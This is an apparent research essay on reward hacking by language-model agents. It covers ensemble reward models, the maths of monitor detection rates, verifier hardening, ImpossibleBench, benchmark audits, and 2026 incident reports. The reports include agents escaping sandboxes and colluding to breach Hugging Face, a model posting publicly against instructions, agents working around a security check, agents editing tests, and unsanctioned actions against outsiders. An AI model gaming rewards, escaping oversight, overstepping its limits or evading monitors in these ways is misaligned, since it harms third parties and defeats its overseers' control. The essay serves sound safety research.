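Suppose three reward models score an honest clean-up 6, 7 and 8, and score one that deletes the tests 4, 9 and 14. The deletion has the higher average, 9 to 7, but its standard deviation is 5, compared with 1 for the honest clean-up. Subtracting one standard deviation from each average leaves 4 for the deletion and 6 for the honest clean-up. If all three models make the same mistake and score the deletion 9, 9.5 and 10, the subtraction leaves it at 9, still above the honest clean-up's 6.

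Researchers knew about this weakness before outcome training became common. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles were an effective defence. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used preferences from people instead of synthetic labels and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real hacks. Reward models that start from the same pretrained network can share its blind spots, and training them on different samples of preferences does not reveal this. Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share most of one network or average the weights of several reward models.

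The newest results are similar. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to judge solutions to maths problems. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the reward kept rising while true accuracy fell, as it had with one judge, apparently because the policy had found answers that all the judges scored highly.

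A stronger claim for ensembles would be that disagreement warns of reward hacking even when the average score doesn't prevent it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, provide some evidence on this. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of better and worse responses with three settings for how closely it had to stay to its original behaviour, then trained it further against the average of three small reward models. They measured damage by how far the learned reward outran true accuracy on maths problems:

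| How closely the model had to stay to its original behaviour | Average disagreement | Damage from reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Loosely | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| Moderately | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| Closely | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Damage rose with disagreement across the three settings, and the most cautious setting did worst, contrary to what Sahoo and colleagues say the field expects. But three settings would fall into this order by chance one time in six. Disagreement is also a poor guide to the amount of damage, since it rose by 3% between the last two settings while the damage more than tripled. Sahoo and colleagues describe how closely disagreement tracked hacking during each run only as "moderate", "higher" and "highest". They also take a negative gap between learned and true reward to mean that the learned reward was too high, although by their own definition it means the learned reward was too low.

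No published study appears to have tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts reward hacking by language model agents that use tools. These agents have many more ways to cheat than a model that only writes out a calculation, and reward models may disagree about a long session for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as an unfamiliar programming language.

### The trainer's uncertainty and the agent's

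Even if an ensemble of reward models caught every hack, it would not make the agent itself uncertain about the reward, as an agent in an assistance game is. The ensemble's uncertainty is available only during training, when the reward models' judgment of each attempt is reduced to a single number and used to update the policy. The agent is then deployed without the reward models.

In the folder example, suppose that nine of ten reward models score deleting the folder at 1 and the tenth scores it at −20. The average is −1.1, so training on it teaches the agent to leave the folder alone. A pessimistic score teaches the same thing more strongly. Either way, the agent learns a fixed rule and gains nothing by asking. An agent that was itself uncertain which score was right, and could ask the user first, could expect 0.9 before subtracting any penalty for asking.

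Letting an agent consult the ensemble at run time would only partly solve this, because reward models can agree where users differ. Most preference-trained reward models assume that the probability of preferring result a to result b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))),

where r is the score. If half the people who supplied the data would delete such a folder and half would keep it, the formula fits best when both results have equal scores. Every well-trained member of the ensemble will then give them nearly equal scores, and there will be almost no disagreement. Yet this is when a question to the user is most valuable. Ensemble disagreement mainly reflects a shortage of data, whereas an assistant also needs to know how much people's wishes vary.

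*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) moves some of the uncertainty into the agent and tests this in grid worlds and simulated control tasks. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and considers how much they disagree when it chooses what to do. This makes it more cautious about actions it knows little about, but it is uncertain about how much reward an action will bring, and the method includes no person who could tell it the goal. Training with hidden goals and REVOIR's run-time calculation are closer to the original idea.

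### Who should pay for this work

Developers already have good reasons to fund better learned rewards, which would let them train models on profitable tasks that lack verifiers. The rePIRL team includes researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, GRACE comes from Apple, and all three RARO researchers are affiliated with Together AI, which sells AI computing. Canon pays for Fanconi's studentship, and Microsoft supported the R-AIRL work. Companies would probably fund another method of raising maths scores without a philanthropic grant.

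The case is better for studies whose main result would be a warning. Companies have some incentive to run these studies, since reward hacking hurts them too, but less incentive to publish the results. A useful experiment would train tool-using agents against an ensemble of reward models for much longer than usual and record how much the reward models disagreed on each attempt. Reviewers who could see everything the agent did, but not its scores, would then mark which attempts were hacks. If disagreement identified hacks better than a single reward model's score, and continued to do so throughout training, developers would have an inexpensive way to detect hacking. If it stopped working just as hacking became common, they would know not to rely on it.

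A university group could afford a first version. R-AIRL used four data-centre GPUs, and rePIRL's maths training for the 3B model took about 13 hours on eight workstation GPUs. Training agents would cost more because their tasks are longer, and the reviewers' time might cost more than the computing. Funders who care about assistance games should also ask for a test that neither IRL study included, in which the user's wishes vary between otherwise identical tasks and the agent can ask about them.

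## Experiments: verifiers and hardened environments

In the experiments on learned rewards, training with a working verifier usually produced better models than training with a reward learned from demonstrations. A developer who already has a verifier may therefore gain more by repairing it and penalising any remaining cheating than by looking for a different reward. This is the main alternative to reviving the older research, and simple arithmetic suggests it is promising.

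### When cheating stops paying

Suppose an honest attempt at a coding task passes the tests 30% of the time. An exploit, meaning a trick that satisfies the tests without doing the task, passes 90% of the time. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so training favours the exploit. The developer then adds a monitor that catches a fraction d of the successful exploits and gives each of those −1. The exploit is now worth

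0.9 × [(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1)] = 0.9(1 − 2d),

while honest work is still worth 0.3. Honest work pays better once d exceeds one third, so even a monitor that misses most exploits can be enough. If a caught exploit scored 0 instead of −1, the monitor would have to catch more than two thirds of them.

More generally, if honest work passes with probability h and the exploit with probability x, honest work pays better when

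d > (1 − h/x) / 2.

| Honest work passes | Exploit passes | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | over 48% |
| 30% | 90% | over 33% |
| 80% | 90% | over 6% |
| 30% | 40% | over 12.5% |
| 30% | 20% | none |

A developer can therefore reduce the burden on the monitor by adding easier tasks, which raises h, or by hardening the environment, which lowers x.

Wong, Engels and Nanda tested both in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let a solution bypass the tests, and ran every experiment ten times with the data in a different order. Including easier problems reduced hacking, as the formula predicts. Closing the loophole made the model much better at solving the problems. When they left it open and penalised hacking with a realistic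 monitor, the model was still hacking at the end of most runs, and it solved the problems about as well as it had at the start.

Fixing a known loophole was therefore far more effective than penalizing agents for exploiting it. But the researchers had built the loophole themselves, and a developer would first have to find any loopholes in their own environment.

### The exploits that training selects

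The arithmetic above overstates the monitor's effectiveness because it treats the detection rate d as fixed. An agent may know several exploits, and training reinforces whichever ones the monitor misses. Suppose nine in ten exploits use a crude trick that the monitor catches 95% of the time, and one in ten uses a subtle trick that it catches 5% of the time. The crude trick is worth 0.9 × (1 − 1.9) = −0.81 to the agent, and the subtle one is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

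Before training, this monitor catches 86% of exploits, far more than the one third it seemed to need. But the subtle trick is worth nearly three times as much as honest work, and as training shifts the agent towards it, the detection rate falls from 86% towards 5%. Honest work is worth more only if d is high enough for every exploit the agent is likely to try, and an agent makes many attempts during training. Wong and colleagues' coding runs had 400 steps of 256 attempts each, about 100,000 in all, so a trick that the model tried once in 10,000 attempts would turn up about ten times.

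To test whether the pattern of a monitor's mistakes matters, Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. Artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. With the 90% version, the researchers put the average reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem. The models learned to exploit the real monitors' systematic mistakes, and did so more often when the monitor had more influence on the reward. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

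### Finding the exploits first

If training tends to find whatever a monitor misses, the developer can have another agent search for it beforehand. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, provide the strongest evidence that this works. Their procedure is automatic:

1. It moves the verifier into a separate sandbox, and copies across only the files that the task should produce.
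2. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
3. If the hacker succeeds, a "fixer" model repairs the verifier, or narrows the list of files that the verifier accepts.
4. A reviewer checks that the repair hasn't changed the task. Known honest solutions must still pass, and a fresh agent must still be able to solve the task.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired version, and the cycle repeats up to 15 times.

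The hacker and fixer both used GPT-5.6-Luna, and stronger models then attacked the result. These are the figures for Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks:

| Environment | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that succeeded with hints about known exploits | Attacks that succeeded with access to the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
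| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| After moving the verifier | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After all repairs | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier provided much of the protection against attacks. When Zeng and colleagues left out that step and kept the rest, attacks with hints still succeeded 82% of the time. The checks on honest solutions were just as important. Without them, the fixer blocked legitimate solutions along with the exploits, and honest attempts passed only 71.2% of the time.

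Results varied with the kind of task. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, the success rate of Opus 5's unaided attacks fell from 93.1% to zero. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, it fell from 90.1% to 35.1%. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, found a similar difference. Its repairs cut the success rate of publicly documented exploits from 62% to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. The KernelBench tasks in that paper all share one verifier, so a repair found on one task protects the others. SETA's tasks vary a great deal, and a laboratory that generates training tasks in bulk would probably have a set more like SETA.

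The averages understate how much the remaining exploits matter in training. Opus 5 beat the repaired verifier on 18 of the 102 Terminal Bench tasks with three unaided attempts at each, and an agent in training may get hundreds. The agent would not normally see the verifier's code, but it would learn something about what the verifier checks from its scores over many attempts, so its success rate could lie between the 12.1% and 63.1% in the table.

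Zeng and colleagues also kept only tasks that the weaker model could solve, where honest work has a large advantage, but developers often want to train on harder ones. If an honest attempt passes 5% of the time and an exploit 12.1%, cheating still earns more reward on average unless a monitor catches over 29% of the cheating. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on reinforcement learning to future research, so their results show that repaired verifiers resist attack but only suggest that agents trained with them would be more honest.

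### Faults in tests that experts had checked

The two hardening papers give different counts of the benchmark tasks an agent can cheat on, though both describe an audit of five benchmarks that produced 3,632 successful cheating runs. The June paper reports 323 vulnerable tasks out of 1,968 (16%), and the October paper reports 409 out of 1,860 (22%). The audit used agents instructed to cheat, so it could detect only the tricks those agents tried.

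Two audits by OpenAI looked for faults of every kind, including tests that reject good work. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers a set of 500 problems from open-source projects that was meant to be unusually reliable. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before it entered the set. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

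The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one reason a model fails. But it amounts to 82 problems, so even if the 362 problems outside this group were all sound, 16% of the whole set was faulty.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while experienced engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken, yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If both figures are right, the model with that score passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have benefited from tests that checked too little, guessed requirements missing from the prompt, or seen some solutions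 before.

Lenient tests and overly strict tests affect training differently. A lenient test rewards unfinished work, which directly encourages reward hacking. This was the label engineers chose most often on 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, and the one agents chose most often on 4.1%. An overly strict test reduces the reward for honest work. If the tests in the opening example wrongly reject half of all correct solutions, honest work passes 15% of the time instead of 30%, and the monitor has to catch 42% of exploits instead of a third. If they reject every correct solution, only cheating is rewarded.

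The audits don't measure the tasks that laboratories use for training, which could be better or worse, and they don't test whether training on faulty tasks makes agents cheat. Many of the faults arise because the benchmarks judge any possible solution with tests that open-source developers wrote to check one particular change. A laboratory that writes its own tasks can avoid this problem.

The second audit also lends some support to hardening. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and the engineers' most common verdict on a task was never "not broken". OpenAI argues that faults have become easier to find because models can now inspect prompts, tests and attempted solutions in detail. The same progress helps an agent find the faults that remain.

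### When the tests contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examined what agents do when they can't pass tests honestly. It changed the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task, and told the agents to follow the written task and leave the tests alone. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects when the researchers changed one expected result, and 54% when they added a test that contradicted an existing one. On short programming puzzles with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to, and others wrote code that behaved differently when tested. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

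Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini then tried several defences. They did not retrain any model:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Ordinary performance recovered and agents could no longer edit the tests, but other ways of cheating remained |
| Tell the agent to stop and explain if a test is wrong | On the puzzles, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33% |
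| Let the agent end the task by flagging it for a human | On the software tasks, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Language models also checked records of the agents' work for cheating. These monitors caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles. On the software tasks, the weaker monitor caught 42–50% and the stronger one 57–65%. All of these rates exceed a threshold of one third, but on an impossible task honest work earns nothing, so the threshold rises to one half. The weaker monitor would then fall short on the software tasks, even before training had begun to select for the exploits it missed.

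These models date from 2025 and varied widely, so current models may behave differently. The experiment is still informative about the older theory, because uncertainty about the goal doesn't explain the cheating, since the instructions made clear that the written task took priority.

The effective remedy that took the least effort gave the agent a way to hand the problem back to a person. An assistance game includes such a person from the start, while ordinary outcome training usually doesn't. But a developer can add a flag to the environment and reward the agent for using it correctly, without using assistance-game theory.

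ImpossibleBench identifies cheating without a judge, because an agent can pass its tasks only by cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gets a similar benefit by planting loopholes in tasks and automatically recording when an agent uses one, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to command-line work. A laboratory could use this method to measure hacking before and after a repair. However, it detects only the use of planted loopholes, so an agent could score well and still exploit one that nobody had noticed.

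### Changing the training method instead

Repairing thousands of environments is laborious, so a training method that avoided bad strategies by itself would be attractive. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested several candidate methods on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. In some puzzles, the agent receives one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO.

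The models showed no such gap before training. After training, the 7-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a visible reward of about 22 in a boat-racing puzzle, but a hidden score near zero. They had learned to repeat a small movement that earned points without going round the track. In a puzzle where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible reward and 25 on the hidden score. That run ended before training had settled.

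The researchers then gave credit for individual steps, encouraged exploration through the prompt or the training objective, and let the model see more of its own history. None of these changes, nor a larger model, solved the problem.

None of the changes repaired the reward, so these results are not evidence against hardening. In the boat race, the much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps almost perfectly but earned a visible reward of 24, about the same as the 22 from the repeated movement. The visible reward therefore gave a model little reason to prefer laps, and the remedy is to reward completed laps. In the supervisor environment, the shortcut earns more reward than the safe route when the supervisor is absent, so a better optimiser would take it more reliably. The remedy there is to apply the penalty whether or not the supervisor is present. Tool-using agents may explore more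 widely than these small models, and Çağatan and Zhao call testing them an important next step.

Another of their puzzles shows that even a correct score can mislead. It tests whether an agent avoids interfering with its own off switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which was not trained on the puzzle, achieved about the highest possible hidden score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square that switches it off for an object to collect. An evaluator who looked only at the score would have counted this as safe behaviour.

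### Scoring by rubric

No test suite settles whether a report or a reorganised repository is good. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a program or a judge model award points for each one. Even if each criterion is reasonable, bad work can still earn a high total.

Wong and colleagues built an environment that shows how. A model writes a short biography of a historical figure and earns points for the number of facts, the proportion that are true, and the quality of the writing. To see the problem, suppose the first criterion is worth the number of facts divided by 20, and ignore the quality of the writing. These numbers are invented:

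| Biography | Points for detail | Points for accuracy | Total | True facts minus false ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 facts, all true | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 20 facts, 14 true | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 8 |

The rubric gives a higher score to the biography with six false statements. Subtracting the number of false facts from the number of true ones fixes this, but would still reward padding the text with trivial truths.

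Their other environment scores medical advice. A response earns 1 if it agrees with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient's own suggestion, which is right half the time. A model that always agreed with the patient would average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so flattery is a good strategy for a model that would be right on less than roughly three quarters of the questions if it ignored the suggestion.

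Hardening can still help here. Wong and colleagues used what they had learned from the coding experiments to design monitors for both environments, and some versions brought hacking down to its level before training. That is encouraging, but the researchers could measure hacking because they had physicians' answers and a way to check facts. A developer with neither couldn't tell a successful repair from one that only taught the model to hide its mistakes better.

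People can judge such work directly. OpenAI describes GDPVal, an evaluation in which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers judge each solution as a whole. It concedes that this takes a lot of resources. At ten minutes per attempt, reviewing the roughly 100,000 attempts in one of the coding runs above would take about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. People can check a sample, but a model has to produce most of the scores. As with other learned reward models, an agent can exploit this model's weaknesses if it trains against it for long enough.

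### What a perfect verifier leaves out

Suppose hardening succeeds completely, and the verifier accepts a result if and only if it is what the user wanted. Two programmers have identical repositories and both type "clean up". One wants the experiments folder deleted and the other needs it. The verifier can score both cases correctly only if it has information that the agent lacks.

If 90% of programmers want the folder deleted, an agent that can't ask does best by always deleting it, and passes 90% of the time. Further training can't raise that figure, because nothing in the prompt or the repository shows which programmers are in the other 10%. If someone could answer the agent's question, and asking reduced the score by 0.05, an agent that always asked would average 0.95 with the same verifier.

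Many unstated wishes are easier to handle because nearly everyone shares them. Almost nobody wants an agent to delete unrelated work, and a developer can add a check for that. An agent can also infer much from its surroundings. OpenAI's investigating agents had access to each task's repository so that they could tell whether nearby code would fill a gap in the instructions or whether nobody could reasonably infer the missing requirement. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) withholds the safety goals entirely, in gridworlds and in text scenarios such as moving a database. The agent has to learn from experience, using a one-bit danger signal, which actions are dangerous. This could teach an agent about hazards that are the same for everyone, but whoever sends the signal must already know what counts as dangerous, and the signal comes too late if the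 agent has just deleted the only copy of a folder.

Another approach is to state the goal explicitly, which helps, but less than one might hope. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. The reasoning version of the model reached 48 without any explanation of the task. They conclude that vague instructions are not the main cause of the failure, since a capable model can infer the goal from the layout. That holds for a racetrack, whose purpose is obvious, but a model can't infer a repository owner's plans from the layout of the repository.

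Hardening, as developers now practise it, may even remove the tasks that would teach an agent to find out what the user wants. Zeng and colleagues keep each task's written instruction fixed while they repair everything around it. OpenAI counts a prompt that omits a requirement as a defect, which is right for a benchmark in which the agent can't ask anyone. Its audit of SWE-bench Verified found that 18.8% of the problems examined (about 26) had tests that demanded features the prompt didn't mention. If a laboratory discards or rewrites every such task, its agents will train only on complete requests, even though users seldom write them.

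These gaps often arose because, as OpenAI points out, the original issues were part of long exchanges between a project's maintainers and its contributors, and a benchmark keeps only the request. Researchers could restore the conversation by adding a simulated maintainer who knows the missing requirement and reveals it only when asked a relevant question. They could then train one agent on these tasks and another on the same tasks with the requirement written into the prompt, using the same hardened verifier for both. If the second agent, simply told to ask when unsure, did just as well on incomplete requests from real users, hiding the requirement during training would have added no benefit beyond hardening.

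## Field reports: what agents did and what monitoring caught

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the tasks and knew roughly what kind of cheating to look for. In the summer of 2026, agents escaped their test environments in ways nobody had planned, and some acted against outside organisations. The organisations that ran the tests published accounts, and independent investigators examined the most serious case.

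Four remedies are worth comparing for each incident: a sounder environment, a monitor, an explicit limit on the agent's scope, and an agent that is unsure what people want. Only incidents that call for the last remedy would directly support reviving assistance-game and value-learning research.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure their full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without direct internet access.

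METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared service that supplied software packages. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' actions and written reasoning. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

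Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the website had no function for setting it. The agent took control of the underlying machine and changed the time. In another, an agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its results with those of a hidden original, but it got hold of the original and copied it. Both attempts earned a reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become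 more common as the run went on. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

A sounder training environment is a good remedy for this cause. On an unsolvable task, honest work earns nothing, so any trick that might pass has a higher expected reward. Suppose passing earns a reward of 1, and a developer also lets agents end a task by reporting that it can't be done, for a reward of 0.05. An agent then does better by stopping unless it thinks its chance of passing, honestly or by cheating, is above 5%. A much larger reward for stopping would teach agents to give up on hard tasks that they could have solved. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini's experiments on impossible tasks suggest that letting agents stop in this way can reduce cheating even without retraining.

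Closing known security holes worked less well. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents in earlier tests had taken control of the package service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route they had used, then resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July and set up new message boards later that day.

### Agents that knew the limits

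The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many recognised that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task, although it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. These agents already knew enough about people's wishes to recognise that they should stop, so making them less certain of the goal would not have addressed the problem.

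Yet agents did ask for help when they were stuck. In May, during training, one agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The main message board in July started similarly, when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked other agents for ideas.

Some agents asked for permission. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked about it on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. Agents also developed conventions for telling each other to wait or stop. But METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that tried. One wrote "No user" when it wondered whether it could notify someone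 about a serious security breach it had noticed.

The agents could ask questions and accept a refusal, but they did both with other agents. An assistance game would have included a person for them to ask and defer to. A developer can provide someone to ask, or a way to report a problem, without adopting the rest of the theory. The developer also has to make clear whose permission counts, because a person gains no control when one agent defers to another.

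### Looking for information about the scorer

The motive for the attack is relevant to the theory of reward uncertainty. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check how they obtained the flag, so they didn't just submit it. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the flags would have passed. Hundreds of agents therefore worked on deceptive ways to pass a check that did not exist, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work.

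One interpretation is that the agents did what the theory predicts of an agent unsure of its reward, but sought information from the scorer instead of from a person. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the scorer checks its method. Submitting the flag immediately then has an expected reward of 0.1. If learning how the scorer works would give the agent a 20% chance of deceiving any check, its expected reward would rise to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the information is worth 0.18.

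A person's objection would not change this calculation. In the off-switch game, the robot gains by waiting because it learns something about its reward from the human's decision. Here, the reward depends on a program, and a person who says "stop" reveals nothing about what the program accepts. The clean-up agent could face the same situation. It should ask the programmer if it is unsure whether she needs the experiments folder, but if it cares only about passing the tests and is unsure whether they cover the folder, it should read the tests.

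METR's evidence for this interpretation comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. A language model read their transcripts and labelled the reasons they gave, often several for one agent:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
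| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. If 15 of the 60 agents belonged in the second group, the two groups would be about equal.

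Other accounts put more weight on the search for answers. OpenAI says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had already described them in July as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. The agent that began the search for Hugging Face logins wanted a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, which could have helped with either aim. The earlier incidents in training also count against the scorer as a general explanation, because those agents were mostly looking for missing files or tools. Interest in the scorer may explain why agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to break rules.

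OpenAI could test the two explanations in a sealed copy of the environment. It would use a scorer that actually checks the method, and give half the agents a full description of the scorer. Those agents would have nothing left to learn about scoring. If they were still as likely as the other agents to break into places that might hold solutions, the search for solutions would be the better explanation.

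Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training assistants in assistance games, where the assistant is supposed to learn the goal by talking to a simulated user. A sufficiently capable tool-using agent might instead look for the written description of the goal, and would then earn a high reward without learning to ask questions. Training with hidden goals therefore needs a hardened environment at least as much as ordinary outcome training does.

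### A public post against instructions

OpenAI's July account of long-horizon models, which can work on a task for hours or days, describes a smaller incident with a different cause. An internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It was instructed to post results only to the company's internal Slack, but the contest instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the result on GitHub.

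OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it. An agent that treats a public post as easy to undo would therefore underestimate the loss from posting by mistake.

Of the incidents described here, this one most resembles the misunderstandings that assistance games address, because the agent had two conflicting instructions. Asking the user would have taken far less time than the hour the agent spent escaping the sandbox. But the user had already answered the question by writing that results should go only to Slack. The agent needed to give that instruction priority over a document it found during the work. It may also have lost track of the instruction, since OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Better memory and a clear order of authority would address the problem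 more directly than making the agent uncertain about its goal.

The problem became visible because this model was more persistent than earlier ones. Those had also tried the contest, but they found no way out of the sandbox and gave up on the public submission. OpenAI says its previous models would stop and return to the user when they met such restrictions. That made them easier to control, but it doesn't show that they understood or respected the limits, since they may have stopped only because they had nothing left to try.

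In another case from the same account, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that judged actions one at a time could miss the purpose of the whole sequence. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the entire session, which is suited to catching this kind of failure.

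### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the activity took place from 25 to 28 July, the attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

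In the most serious incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get its code into a project run by someone outside the test. The maintainer rejected the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the incident the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not explicitly told them what they were prohibited from doing there. AISI's report listed this omission as one of five possible contributing factors, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had also disabled some of the models' cybersecurity safeguards to measure their full ability.

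The older research has more to offer here than in the Hugging Face case, because the agents' scope was partly undefined. An agent unsure whether it could contact outsiders had a good reason to ask the evaluators. Still, 112 of the 122 runs included no recorded action of this kind, so agents usually kept to reasonable limits without being told. Most people would also know, without a rule, that a security test doesn't authorise them to deceive a stranger.

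An explicit list of prohibited actions is the easiest remedy to test. AISI could add the list, replace outside systems with realistic copies, and repeat the evaluation. If 122 new runs produced no unsanctioned actions, the true rate under those conditions would probably be below about 2.5%. That would be a clear improvement on the original 8%, but it could still mean hundreds of incidents in tens of thousands of runs.

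### Agents that held back

Some agents in the Hugging Face incident limited their own actions. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another obtained access that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. It decided not to use that access because of the ethical risks, but kept exploring the system with stolen login details. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in.

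The same models may behave much better in ordinary use. OpenAI ran the July tests with short, generic instructions, whereas its coding product, Codex, uses a more detailed system prompt that tells the agent to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production prompt, together with the software that connects the model to its tools, could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold.

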